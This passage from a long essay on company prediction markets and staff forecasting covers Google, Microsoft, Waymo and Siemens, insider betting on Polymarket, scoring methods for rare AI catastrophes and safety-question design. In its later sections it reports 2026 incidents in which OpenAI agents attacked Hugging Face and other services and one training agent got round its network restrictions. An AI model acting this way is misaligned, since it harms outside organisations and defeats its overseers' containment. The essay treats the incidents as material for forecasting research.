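Cowgill and Zitzewitz's remaining explanation is legal. One engineer's knowledge of a late component may mean little to an investor, but a price that combines what 200 employees know could reveal that a major product is about to fail. The company might then have to stop employees from trading its shares, or tell shareholders about the problem early.

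Shareholders lose if a chief executive closes a market to escape blame, but they may gain if the company closes it to prevent insider trading. Outsiders cannot tell which reason applied at the four companies, because an executive who feared blame could also have cited the legal risk.

### Six missed quarters at Google

One senior executive at Google reacted differently to an embarrassing forecast. Traders on Prophit, Google's first internal market, had given the company very little chance of hiring someone to lead an important new project, a goal it had set and missed for six quarters in a row. At a company-wide meeting, the executive joked about the staff's "lack of brown-nosing", then explained that managers had looked into the problem, adjusted their plans for the new team and made hard decisions about what kind of candidate they wanted. Google filled the post the following quarter.

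After six failures, the executive could tell without a market that the search was going badly. Cowgill and Zitzewitz believe that the market price helped by embarrassing managers into trying harder. It could embarrass them because the whole company saw it. At another company, managers might have closed the market because of the same publicity.

The goal was also fairly safe to discuss. A slow executive search does not suggest that a product is defective, and the person responsible could joke about it in front of the staff. Google might have made the hire that quarter anyway.

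### Deadline markets at Siemens and Microsoft

Siemens ran one of the earliest company prediction markets, on whether a software project would meet its deadline. A few dozen traders used real money, which Siemens subsidised. The market predicted that the company would definitely miss the deadline, when its usual planning tools suggested that it could still meet it. Gerhard Ortner of the University of Vienna reported on the market in 1998, and the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz summarised the result in 2004. *Prediction Markets in The Corporate Setting*, a report that Yagudin, Sempere and Lifland wrote for the lending company Upstart in October 2021, quotes their summary.

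Yagudin and colleagues list the Siemens market as predicting deadlines better than other methods, so the project was presumably late. If so, its traders did not share the planners' optimism, unlike Google's traders, who overpriced the "on time" outcome. But this is a single well-known success, and these summaries describe the forecast's accuracy, not how Siemens's managers responded.

Microsoft's markets have left more evidence of how people inside the company received them. *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007) describes two systems. Todd Proebsting of Microsoft Research ran the first from 2003 to 2006, with a text display like a stock exchange's. Its successor, PredictionPoint, replaced that display with betting and graphical sliders to make the system easier to use. One product group's markets covered its schedule and the number of bugs in its software.

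Hanson, commenting on Berg's presentation in his own slides of the same date, found it striking that schedule forecasts had been a "big win" but attracted "low interest". He had promoted such markets for years, so his praise warrants some caution, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the lack of interest. Microsoft had already made its system easier to use, which suggests that a clumsy display was not the main obstacle.

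### Safety forecasts at Waymo

Dan Schwarz worked on safety measurement at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, before he created Google's second internal market. He writes in Asterisk that Waymo's engineering priorities depended on which projects people expected to improve safety most, and that engineers disagreed widely about this. The company had about 1,000 employees, and its divisions had different access to safety data and defined their measures differently.

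Schwarz built a prototype market to forecast his team's safety metrics and showed the results to every senior manager who would meet him. One vice president said the forecasts would help divisions understand each other's metrics, but then objected that his division was trying to restrict this kind of information. Schwarz found no manager willing to support the market, and left Waymo less than a year after joining.

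Waymo had good reason to be careful. It had sued Uber in 2017, alleging that a former Waymo engineer had stolen its technology, and Schwarz writes that the restrictions tightened afterwards. The vice president did not dispute the forecasts or complain that they were bad news. An AI developer that limits access to an unreleased model's test results could also turn down a market to keep those results confidential. It might still accept a forecasting poll, because the organisers can send the combined answer to a few managers without showing it to the staff. Staff would still need to see enough of the results to make a useful forecast.

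### Accuracy and the data-centre forecasts

Schwarz faced a different problem after returning to Google, where he worked on forecasts that guided purchases of computers, power and land for data centres. Google could waste hundreds of millions of dollars if the forecasts were too high, or run short of computing capacity for its main products if they were too low. Most of the managers responsible accepted that a market would make the forecasts more accurate.

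However, managers at Google had little reason to want that. Hundreds of people produced or used the forecasts, and managers gained more by making the process transparent, easy to adjust and compatible with other systems. The forecasts also helped determine which parts of the business would get scarce machines. If managers raised one product's forecast to give it priority, a market forecast would show that their figure was partly a decision about who should get the machines.

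Bo Cowgill, who had helped create Prophit, had advised treating each manager as a customer with particular needs, and Schwarz also blames himself for putting too little effort into this. He ran trials for one division after another. Most managers were supportive, but few would commit staff or money.

### Politics or cost

Hanson's explanation is political. As Yagudin and colleagues summarise it, prediction markets expose hypocrisy and take away people's excuses. In one of his examples, someone volunteers to lead a hiring committee, hoping to choose a candidate who is decent for the company and even better for their own faction. A market forecasting which candidate would perform best would make this hard to hide.

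Yagudin and colleagues put more weight on whether a forecast is worth its cost, although they also count social disruption as a drawback. In their hypothetical example, 20 employees paid $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a market, which costs the company $1,000 to $40,000 for a single question. The company benefits only if the answer changes a decision.

A forecast can be more accurate than the official one and still fail this test. Suppose postponing a launch now would cost $100,000, but finishing late after the company has booked its advertising would cost $300,000. The real chance of finishing on time is 35%.

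| Chance of "on time" that managers accept | Loss they expect if they keep the date | Decision | Real expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $30,000 | Keep | $195,000 |
| 75% | $75,000 | Keep | $195,000 |
| 60% | $120,000 | Postpone | $100,000 |
| 35% | $195,000 | Postpone | $100,000 |

If the official forecast is 90%, a staff forecast of 75% saves no money, because managers keep the date either way. A staff forecast of 60% saves $95,000 because it leads them to change the date. It is still 25 points too high, but the error it shares with the official forecast costs nothing here because an accurate forecast would lead to the same decision.

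In 2007 Hanson proposed finding out why companies ignore forecasts by listing the plausible theories, working out where their predictions differ and comparing those predictions with actual cases. The first theory on his list was that the extra accuracy may not be worth the time. If that is the main reason, managers should lose interest in any forecast that would not change a decision, whether the news is good or bad. If the main reason is political, they should resist most when a forecast threatens somebody.

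The four market closures fit the political explanation better than one based on cost. A market costs about the same to run whether the price is 90% or 20%, yet the managers closed these markets after bad news. Legal caution could also explain the timing.

Other markets ended without any sign that a forecast had offended anyone. Yagudin and colleagues say that Hewlett-Packard seems to have stopped running its market when its collaboration with the California Institute of Technology ended, and that Google's first market, Prophit, stopped after its main supporters left. Schwarz writes that Prophit's creators had meant to turn it into a public product, but could not get regulators' approval and then struggled to get engineers to work on it. Cowgill later wrote that they should have treated the internal market as a product in its own right.

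Koch's market, which ran for nearly five years, is consistent with both theories. Its questions about outside events mattered to the business and embarrassed nobody. Schwarz came to think that forecasting competitors' progress avoids almost all the difficulties of forecasting a company's own. If he is right, cost is not the whole explanation, because a question about Microsoft costs roughly as much to ask as one about Google.

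Yagudin and colleagues also argue that no company could keep a highly useful method to itself, because employees would take it with them when they changed jobs. This doesn't count against Hanson's theory, because managers at the next company would have the same reasons to refuse a market, even if an employee who had seen one work wanted it.

Cost and neglect probably explain why most company markets lapse or never start, while politics probably explains why managers sometimes close a market that is working. Yagudin and colleagues are much more confident that companies fail to adopt markets than about any particular reason.

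### Inside information and public markets

For legal reasons, Google kept the goals that mattered most to its share price off its internal market. Companies now have another reason for caution, because employees can use public prediction markets to bet on events inside the company without buying its shares.

In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* (27 May 2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering against a Google software engineer. Prosecutors allege that he looked up confidential data with an internal tool and used it to bet on Polymarket, a public prediction market. According to the complaint, he risked about $2.75 million between October and December 2025 and made about $1.2 million.

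The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US derivatives markets, filed its own civil complaint. According to its release, reposted by Mondo Visione as *CFTC Charges Google Employee With Insider Trading In Search Result-Related Event Contracts* (2026), the information concerned Google's official Year in Search list for 2025. The commission wants the court to order the employee to give up his profits, pay restitution and penalties, and stop trading.

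A court may reject these allegations, and the engineer's lawyers asked in early September for the charges to be dismissed (Slashdot, *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling*, 2026). Google told reporters that all employees could use the tool, but that using confidential information to bet was a serious breach of its policies (CBS News, *Google employee accused of making over $1.2M on Polymarket through insider trading*, 2026).

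An internal market could make this kind of trading easier, although the allegations do not involve one. If a company showed all its staff a price of 20% for a launch by June while a public market put the chance at 70%, any employee could profit from the difference, even one who knew nothing about the product. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) advises companies to check whether their insider-trading, confidentiality and personal-trading policies cover these bets.

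A private AI developer has the same problem. *DOJ and CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases in Prediction Markets* (2026), by another law firm, Akin Gump, extends similar advice to privately held companies, because an employee can misuse inside information in prediction markets even if the employer has no listed shares.

The legal risk is a better argument for a confidential poll than for having no forecasts. If the main worry is that thousands of employees can see a sensitive number, the company can keep collecting forecasts and show the combined result only to people who already have access to similar secrets. It could also forbid staff to bet on its affairs elsewhere. Executives who saw the forecast might still have to stop trading shares or disclose the problem.

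### What the cases leave out

Managers have little reason to tell outsiders that they added engineers to a project after seeing a low market price and then finished on time, and even less reason to tell them about closing a market. Cowgill and Zitzewitz learned about other companies' markets from conference talks and interviews, and they name the companies they interviewed only with permission. The four closures they report are therefore a minimum, and they can't be turned into a rate because nobody knows how many markets produced unwelcome forecasts that managers tolerated or used.

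Closures can also distort the evidence on accuracy. If managers tend to close markets that forecast trouble, the markets left for researchers to study will contain too many optimistic forecasts and harmless topics. A researcher might then blame the traders for optimism that is partly due to which markets survived.

The people who give these accounts also have interests. Cowgill and Schwarz describe the reception of markets they built. Yagudin and colleagues recommend that most companies use alternatives to internal markets, and their list of alternatives includes their own forecasting consultancy. These interests don't make the accounts false, but managers at Waymo or the four unnamed companies might explain their decisions differently.

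Cowgill and Zitzewitz hoped to choose at random which of Google's goals would have a market, then test whether having one made a goal more likely to succeed. They gave up because even Google had too few suitable goals to detect a plausible effect, which is partly why the hiring story remains an anecdote. For example, with 60 goals in each group and half of them normally met, a market would have to raise the success rate by about 25 percentage points for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

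### Commitments to respond

The Google executive chose to answer the traders, and nothing in the other accounts suggests that managers had to reply. Before anyone knows which forecasts will be unwelcome, a company could set rules for when managers must respond.

To stop managers from closing a market or poll after bad news, a company could promise to keep each one open until the question is settled, unless the board agrees to end it. An outside custodian could run the system under a contract that the project's managers cannot cancel.

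A company could require managers to respond to forecasts they would otherwise ignore. For instance, if the staff forecast fell 20 points below the official one, the project's manager might have ten working days to reply in writing. The manager could change the plan or defend it, but would have to give reasons and a probability. Once the project ended, the company could score that probability alongside the staff's. The manager would sometimes be right. Ford's experts, for example, knew things that its traders did not.

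If staff share management's optimism, a poorly chosen trigger for demanding a reply from managers will miss most of the projects in trouble. Cowgill and Zitzewitz's estimates for deadline markets at Google imply that a project was more likely than not to be late unless its "on time" contract traded above about 83 cents. A rule that demanded a reply only when the price fell below 50 cents would therefore miss many projects that were probably going to be late. The statistical uncertainty in their estimate of optimism alone means the break-even price could be anywhere from about 65 to 100 cents. A trigger based on the gap between the official and staff forecasts also fails when both are equally too high. A company would need its own record of finished projects to set either trigger.

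Managers can also manipulate a trigger with little loss. Suppose the trigger is 70%, the price is 68% and the project's manager agrees with the price. With an automated market maker on a scale of 100 points, the manager would lose only about 0.2 points on average by pushing the price up to 71%. Basing the trigger on the average price over a week would make this harder, because other traders would have time to push the price back down.

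Sending the forecast to the board would make it harder for a manager to use a noisy measure as an excuse, because the people who judge the manager would see the warning before the result. The custodian should send it directly so that nobody can soften it. Directors might receive only the forecasts that set off a trigger, together with the managers' replies. Company lawyers may object that such a document could later appear in a lawsuit, but that possibility also gives directors a reason to read it.

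An AI developer could require that if staff put the chance of a serious incident above 5%, the board must read management's reply before the release goes ahead. This rule would give employees more reason to misstate their estimates. Someone whose shares would lose value if the release were delayed could enter 4% instead of 8%, and anonymity would not remove that incentive.

Forecasters may also lose points when managers act on their forecasts. In the earlier example, an engineer moves the price of "on time" from 90% to her belief of 60%, and expects to gain about 31 points. Suppose that managers see the new price, fix the problem and raise the chance of finishing on time to 90%. She then has a 10% chance of gaining 139 points and a 90% chance of losing 41, so she expects to lose about 23. If she foresees this, she has a reason not to trade.

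To avoid penalising an employee whose forecast leads managers to change a plan, the company could make the question conditional on the plan staying the same and cancel the bets if it changes. The employee would still earn nothing for the warning, so the company might also pay her a small bonus. If the bonus were large, staff could profit by raising false alarms.

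## Writing questions about rare, distant or catastrophic AI outcomes

If a board must read management's reply whenever staff put the chance of a serious incident above 5%, everyone has to agree on what counts as a serious incident. The board also needs some evidence that events staff give a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. For product launches, a company can get the definition and the evidence fairly quickly. Both are harder to get for AI failures, because nobody would be left to settle bets on the worst ones, and many others are rare, far off or open to argument.

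### Where ordinary scoring fails

Staff cannot collect winnings after a disaster that kills them. Suppose a company gives prizes for the best Brier scores on whether an AI system will cause such a disaster. An employee who believes the chance is 10% can win only if the disaster doesn't happen, and in that case a 10% forecast scores 0.01 and a 0% forecast scores a perfect 0. She therefore does best to enter 0% whatever she believes. In a market, the price would fall towards zero for the same reason, even if every trader were frightened. If an accident would bankrupt the company but leave its staff alive, an outside custodian can solve the problem by holding the prize money.

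Contracts on distant questions tie up traders' money for years. Suppose traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere, and a contract pays 1 point in ten years if an event has happened by then. A trader who believes the chance is 60% should pay no more than 0.37, the present value of 0.60 in ten years. She should not bet against the event unless the price is above about 0.75. She has no reason to trade between those prices, so a market that opened at an official forecast of 70% could stay there for years. On a 90-day contract, the range shrinks to between about 0.59 and 0.605. Play money avoids this problem because it earns no interest, but an employee who expects to leave in three years still has little reason to think hard about a ten-year question.

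Forecasters also get very little feedback on rare events. If one employee puts the chance of a serious incident in any quarter at 2% and another puts it at 10%, a manager who initially considers both estimates equally likely to be right should be only 58% confident in the 2% estimate after a year without an incident, and still only about 85% confident after five.

Finally, a forecast may lead managers to prevent the event. Acting on an engineer's warning can lose her points and distort the company's record of how accurate its staff are. Suppose staff correctly give 50 possible incidents a 20% chance each. If managers did nothing, about ten would happen. If managers dealt with the causes and cut each risk to 5%, two or three would happen, and staff would appear to have exaggerated the danger fourfold. Cancelling a question whenever the plan changes avoids this, but then the company can score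 only the warnings that managers ignored.

### How many questions a company would need

A standard formula gives a rough idea of how many settled questions a company needs to detect a bias:

questions needed = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f × (1 − f) ÷ d²

Here f is how often the events happen and d is the gap between that frequency and the forecast. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real bias.

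| Forecast | Actual frequency | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | 29 |
| 60% | 50% | 196 |
| 2% | 5% | about 400 |

The formula overstates the number of questions needed for rare events, and an exact calculation for the last row gives a figure nearer 300. With either figure, a company could discover a bias as large as the one on Google's deadlines within a year or so, but would need far longer to learn that its staff were underestimating a rare accident by more than half. Google opened at least 25 markets a quarter. At that rate, 196 questions take about two years and 400 take four. A safety team that asks four questions a quarter would need about 12 years to ask 196 and 25 years to ask 400.

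These figures also assume that the outcomes are independent, which they are not if one weakness in a shared network can cause incidents on several projects at once. With 25 questions a quarter and a correlation of 0.1 between outcomes in the same quarter, the company would need 3.4 times as many questions, or about 670 instead of 196.

Companies can shorten the wait by asking about smaller events that happen more often. These questions depend on a precise description of each event, which is surprisingly hard to write.

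### A pause on "all training runs above a certain size"

In March 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing "all training runs above a certain size" for safety reasons. At one point, 85 forecasters put the chance at 2.5% (Metaculus, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all*, 2024). By late 2025 the forecast had fallen to 0.1%, according to a list of related questions beside Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023). The play-money site Manifold ran a copy of the question, and the resolution criteria in its *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* state that "the length of the pause does not matter".

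OpenAI announced two pauses in 2026, but both came after the question's deadline and so didn't count. If the deadline had been a year later, forecasters would have had a lot to argue about.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes the first. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.) At the time of publication, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller-scale training continued.

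OpenAI clearly announced the pause and gave safety as a reason. It chose which runs to stop by the type of training and the purpose of the model, and did not say that it had stopped all runs above any particular size. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) mentions only pausing "certain frontier training". The two-week pause had also ended by the time of the announcement, so it is arguable whether OpenAI was announcing that it "is pausing" anything except the largest run.

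That run raises another problem, because the question never defines "a certain size". If a company holds back only its largest run, it has paused every run above the size of its second largest. On this reading, any company that delayed its biggest run for safety reasons would satisfy the question. Few of the forecasters who said 0.1% can have meant that, and a sensible judge would probably have answered No in August.

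September's pause is closer to a Yes. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got round its network restrictions and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Inference means running a trained model.

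The phrase "with tool-use" could limit only the inference or the training as well. If it limits both, OpenAI could have continued to train its best models on tasks without tools. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026), an OpenAI employee posted that "all inference" for those models had stopped, which is a broader claim than the official report makes. OpenAI also defined the pause by capability instead of size, so a very large run for a less capable model could have gone ahead. Most judges would probably have accepted the pause anyway, since the most capable models usually need the largest runs, but a strict judge could reasonably have refused. Manifold's copy of the question refers readers to fine print on Metaculus, which might settle some of these points.

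News reports of the August pause would not have settled the matter. The summary of TIME's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) said that OpenAI had paused "frontier training efforts", while Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) said that it had paused "some aspects" of training. A forecaster who had bet on Yes could have cited the TIME summary, and one who had bet on No could have cited the Fortune article.

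A clearer version would be:

> Between 1 July and 31 December 2026, will OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announce on its own website that it has stopped all training that involves tools for the models it calls its most capable, and give safety or security as a reason? The stop must still be in force 72 hours after the announcement. It counts even if training without tools continues, but not if some runs that use tools continue on those models. Two judges with no stake in the companies will decide by 31 January 2027, using only the companies' official statements. If those statements leave any condition in doubt, the answer is No.

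The question now resolves No for the August pause, because some training of Astra, the most capable of the models concerned, continued under stricter controls. It resolves Yes for the September pause, however one reads "with tool-use". OpenAI announced that pause on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from when OpenAI stopped the first run, although it stopped the others later. Measuring the 72 hours from the announcement avoids a dispute over when the pause began.

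The new version leaves out the August pause, which delayed OpenAI's research and may have mattered more. The organisers could add a second question about partial pauses, but broadening the first to include them would bring back the old disputes.

Another option is to set a numerical threshold. One scenario in *AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* (the Future of Life Institute) includes a treaty banning training runs that use more than about 10²⁸ computing operations. This threshold is precise, and although outsiders often cannot find out how much computation a run has used, a company's staff could check internal records.

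### Four questions for a company's staff

The easiest questions to settle may reveal the least about safety. A company can create a board risk committee, for example, without making anything safer. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs create a board risk committee*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked Metaculus forecasters whether each of three AI companies would create one before 2025. Three weeks after the deadline, the site recorded Yes for OpenAI and No for Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

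With internal records, a company can poll staff about more important events and still settle the questions clearly. The four questions below would have covered the 90 days from 1 July to 28 September 2026. The last column applies them to incidents OpenAI has disclosed.

| Will this happen by 28 September? | Source | Judge | Answer for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent in training, testing or internal use acts on an outside computer system without permission | Security logs and reports from outside organisations | Outside security firm | Yes |
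| A training run continues for over an hour after a reviewer acknowledges an alert that an agent has got round its network restrictions | Alert and shutdown logs | Outside security firm | Yes |
| The company postpones a model's general release by 14 days or more for safety or security reasons | The release plan as of 1 July and the minutes of release meetings | Outside custodian | Depends on the internal plan |
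| The company suspends staff access to a model for at least 24 hours because of behaviour that its earlier tests missed | Access logs and the written reason for the suspension | Outside custodian | Depends on the date and length of the suspension |

The attack on Hugging Face in July settles the first question, and Fortune reports that the agents also hacked four other services. But "without permission" still needs a definition. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) describes another incident that summer, in which agents collected freely available information from the US Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online, which went beyond their instructions. They had not necessarily entered any system against its owner's wishes, though. The question should say that an action counts if either the task's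 instructions or the system's owner did not allow it.

Companies may not discover an incident until long after it happens. OpenAI announced in late September that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The judges should therefore wait a few months after the deadline before recording a No. Once staff expect at least one incident, asking how many organisations will be affected would be more informative than asking a yes-or-no question.

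The choice of source also matters, because a question resolved only by a company's own disclosures would ignore outside evidence. OpenAI has a framework for tracking and disclosing unexpected behaviour by its models, which could supply many of the answers, but the company decides what to disclose. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this when the Los Angeles Times reported it.

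On the second question, OpenAI said in August that its teams should pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts was false. Business Standard reported that in the incident of 20 September, the run did not stop automatically when expected, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Some employees may know whether an automatic shutdown works reliably, so a forecast on this could reveal something that managers have not heard.

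The third question concerns OpenAI's Astra model. Axios reported in August, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), that the timing of the release had been unclear even before the slowdown. OpenAI later said that it had delayed parts of the release. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements whether the delay was three days or three months. A custodian who had received the internal plan on 1 July could tell, and managers could not prevent the question from resolving Yes by quietly changing the planned date.

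The fourth question is based on OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company gave some staff access to a model designed to work on tasks for a long time, then paused access after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had not caught. OpenAI published this account on 20 July. If the suspension began in June, the answer would be No, so the question has to use the date the suspension began, not the date OpenAI disclosed it.

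These questions were written with hindsight, so they were bound to fit the incidents. A committee meeting in June 2026 might have asked about customers misusing a model instead, and learned nothing about its own agents. The answers also don't show whether staff would have forecast these incidents well.

The company would also need to exclude anyone who decides when to stop a run or what to write in the log, since they could change the outcome they were betting on. A good record on such questions does not guarantee good forecasts of a catastrophe, because staff who correctly predict small containment failures may still share a mistaken belief about how likely such a failure is to become a disaster.

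### Breaking a distant event into nearer ones

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) argues that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risks because feedback on accuracy is slow and it is hard to find near-term events that stand in for the long-run outcome. Conditional trees are meant to help find such events. Forecasters choose an early indicator, estimate how likely it is, and then estimate how likely the distant event would be if the indicator occurs and if it doesn't.

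Suppose staff see a 10% chance of a major loss of control over an AI system by 2040, and a 30% chance that an agent will escape its test environment in the next 90 days. They would raise the 2040 estimate to 17% if an agent escaped and lower it to 7% if none did. These numbers are consistent, since 0.3 × 17 + 0.7 × 7 = 10. If they would lower the estimate only to 9.5% if the company created a board risk committee, and raise it only to 10.5% if it did not, the committee is a much less useful indicator than an escape.

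The company can score the 30% forecast within months. If an agent escapes, the company can also check whether staff raise their long-run forecast as they said they would. But it cannot check whether 17% was right. If staff all believe that the company would contain any escape, they will put that figure too low, and their good scores on the 90-day question may make the error more convincing.

Such errors compound in longer trees. For example, a disaster might require three steps, and staff might estimate their chances at 30%, 40% and 50%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these gives a 6% chance of disaster. If each estimate is 10 percentage points too low, the real chance is 12%.

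### Scoring people against one another

When nobody will ever learn the outcome, organisers can compare a forecast with other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed doing this with forecasters who have good records. The organisers divide them into two separate groups, ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast, and give prizes to those who come closest.

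To compare decisions, a company might ask forecasters for the chance of an incident if it delays a release and the chance if it does not. The difference can be a misleading estimate of the effect of delaying. Karger and colleagues explain why, using the example of mask mandates in the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments are more likely to require masks when deaths are high, so a forecaster may expect more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if masks save lives.

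The same thing could happen with AI releases. Suppose 30% of models have worrying test results, and the company delays 80% of those and 10% of the others. Delay halves the chance of a serious incident, from 30% to 15% for the worrying models and from 2% to 1% for the rest. An accurate forecaster should put the chance of an incident at about 12% if the company delays and 4% if it does not, because the company mostly delays the risky models. Karger and colleagues would instead have forecasters assume that the policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same. Nobody can observe what happens both with and without the policy, so these forecasts have to be scored another way.

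Reciprocal scoring relies on forecasters expecting one another to try. In an example from the paper, three forecasters estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all do serious research and say 500 million, but they would also win if they all said zero without doing any work. Karger and colleagues show that only the well-researched answer remains stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard and they expect careful research to lead to the same answer.

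Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the natural focal point for people who expect others to aim for accuracy. Inside a company, the official forecast is a more obvious focal point, because everyone has heard it and knows that their colleagues have too.

The main test of the method used ten questions about public events a few weeks ahead, including Covid-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to three groups. The first could win prizes for accuracy, the second could win prizes for coming close to the answers of a panel of forecasters with excellent records, and the third had no incentive to be accurate. On the main measure, the first two groups did about equally well and both beat the third (standardised median errors of −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, where lower is better). On a second measure,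 which also scored participants' uncertainty ranges, the first group did slightly better than the second (p = 0.03).

This is encouraging, but participants were predicting the views of people known to be accurate, whereas staff would be scored against each other. Suppose the median employee gives a safeguard a 60% chance of working, the real chance is 35%, and one employee has private evidence for 35%. If the score is the squared distance from her colleagues' median, she loses 625 points by entering 35 and nothing by entering 60. She is much like Prendergast's yes man, except that she has to guess her colleagues' opinion instead of the boss's.

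Karger and colleagues recognise both parts of this problem. They suggest choosing forecasters with strong records to counter shared bias, and using large teams that share what they find to counter the temptation to ignore private information. If each of 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This works for a fact in an obscure newspaper article, but much less well for a test result that four people are allowed to see.

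A company could reduce the first problem by scoring staff against an outside panel, as in the experiment. The panel would need to see the employees' evidence. Otherwise, staff would score best by guessing what uninformed outsiders think.

### Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a method in 2004 that does not simply reward the most common answer. In Bayesian truth serum, each person answers a question and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns points if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

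points for an answer = ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

The predicted share is a type of average of everyone's predictions, and people earn further points for predicting the shares accurately. If 40% of staff say that a serious incident will happen within ten years, and the average prediction was 25%, answering "yes" earns ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or about 0.47 points, and answering "no" loses about 0.22.

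Honesty is the best strategy because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence about what others think. An employee who expects an incident will usually give a higher estimate of how many colleagues expect one than an employee who does not. She should therefore expect others to underestimate how common her answer is, and expect to do best by giving it. The proof assumes many respondents who reason correctly from the same starting beliefs.

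Karger and colleagues cite 2017 work by Frank and others showing that the method made people more honest in online surveys. It can also favour an informed minority. If 30% of staff say "yes" and the average prediction was that 15% would, "yes" earns points even though most staff disagree.

But the method rewards sincere answers, which may be wrong. Suppose staff have all seen the same reassuring demonstration. If 95% say "no" and staff predicted that 90% would, "no" earns a small positive score, while the 5% who say "yes" lose about 0.69 points each, even if they are right. Like anonymity, the method may bring out doubts that staff are hiding, but it cannot make them doubt something they sincerely believe.

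### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can score forecasts without knowing the outcome. People forecast one at a time, and each sees all the earlier forecasts. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability, such as 10%. The last forecast is then used in place of the actual outcome. The last few people receive a flat fee, because too little new information arrived after them. Everyone before them earns points according to how far they moved the forecast towards the last one.

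Suppose an engineer moves the market's estimate that a safeguard works from 90% to 60%, using the scale of 100 points from the earlier examples. If later colleagues find her evidence convincing and the market closes at 50%, she earns about 49 points. If they share the company's optimism and it closes at 85%, she loses about 14, even if the safeguard does not work.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by misreporting if everyone else is honest. Forecasters earn nothing for repeating the previous forecast. The proof assumes that everyone is rational, starts from the same beliefs and has evidence that is unrelated to other people's once the true answer is known. People who have all watched the same misleading demonstration do not meet the last condition. If the shared starting belief is wrong, there is never an outcome to correct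 it.

There is little practical evidence for the design. Earlier methods that score people against one another have had limited and mixed results, according to Srinivasan and colleagues. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which researchers settled by its final prices because the replications were taking too long. The market turned out to have predicted 75% of the replications correctly. But the traders had believed that real results would decide their winnings, so it did not test a market that settles itself. The review compares an ordinary market settled by its own prices to a financial bubble, since a contract would be worth only what other traders thought it was worth.

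### Testing a random few

Some questions go unanswered only because answering them costs too much. A company might have 40 safeguards but only enough money to have outside specialists attack four of them for a month each. Staff could forecast whether each of the 40 would survive such an attack. After the poll closes, the company could pick four at random, test them, and score everyone on the results. Nobody would know in advance which forecasts would count, so each person would do best by being honest about all 40. Four results are far too few to measure a bias of 10 percentage points. But if staff had given all four safeguards a 95% chance of surviving and two failed, managers would have good reason to doubt the other 36 forecasts, even if staff agreed closely on them.

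## Staff forecasts and surveys inside AI developers

AI developers publish little about what their own staff expect. The best-documented examples are a forecasting contest at Google in 2022 and a few surveys that Anthropic ran before releasing new Claude models. None of them collected and scored staff estimates of the probability of a safety failure.

### Google's contest on language models

By early 2022, Dan Schwarz, who had created Google's second internal market, Gleangen, thought that developing large language models well was the company's most important challenge. He met the heads of the teams behind LaMDA, Google's main language model at the time, and they agreed on two kinds of question. Some covered technical milestones, such as how many parameters the next LaMDA would have (parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and their count is a rough measure of its size). Others covered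 products, such as whether Google would build language models into Gmail by spring 2023. Google paid for prizes, and the LLM Forecasting Contest opened around mid-2022, as Schwarz recounts in Asterisk.

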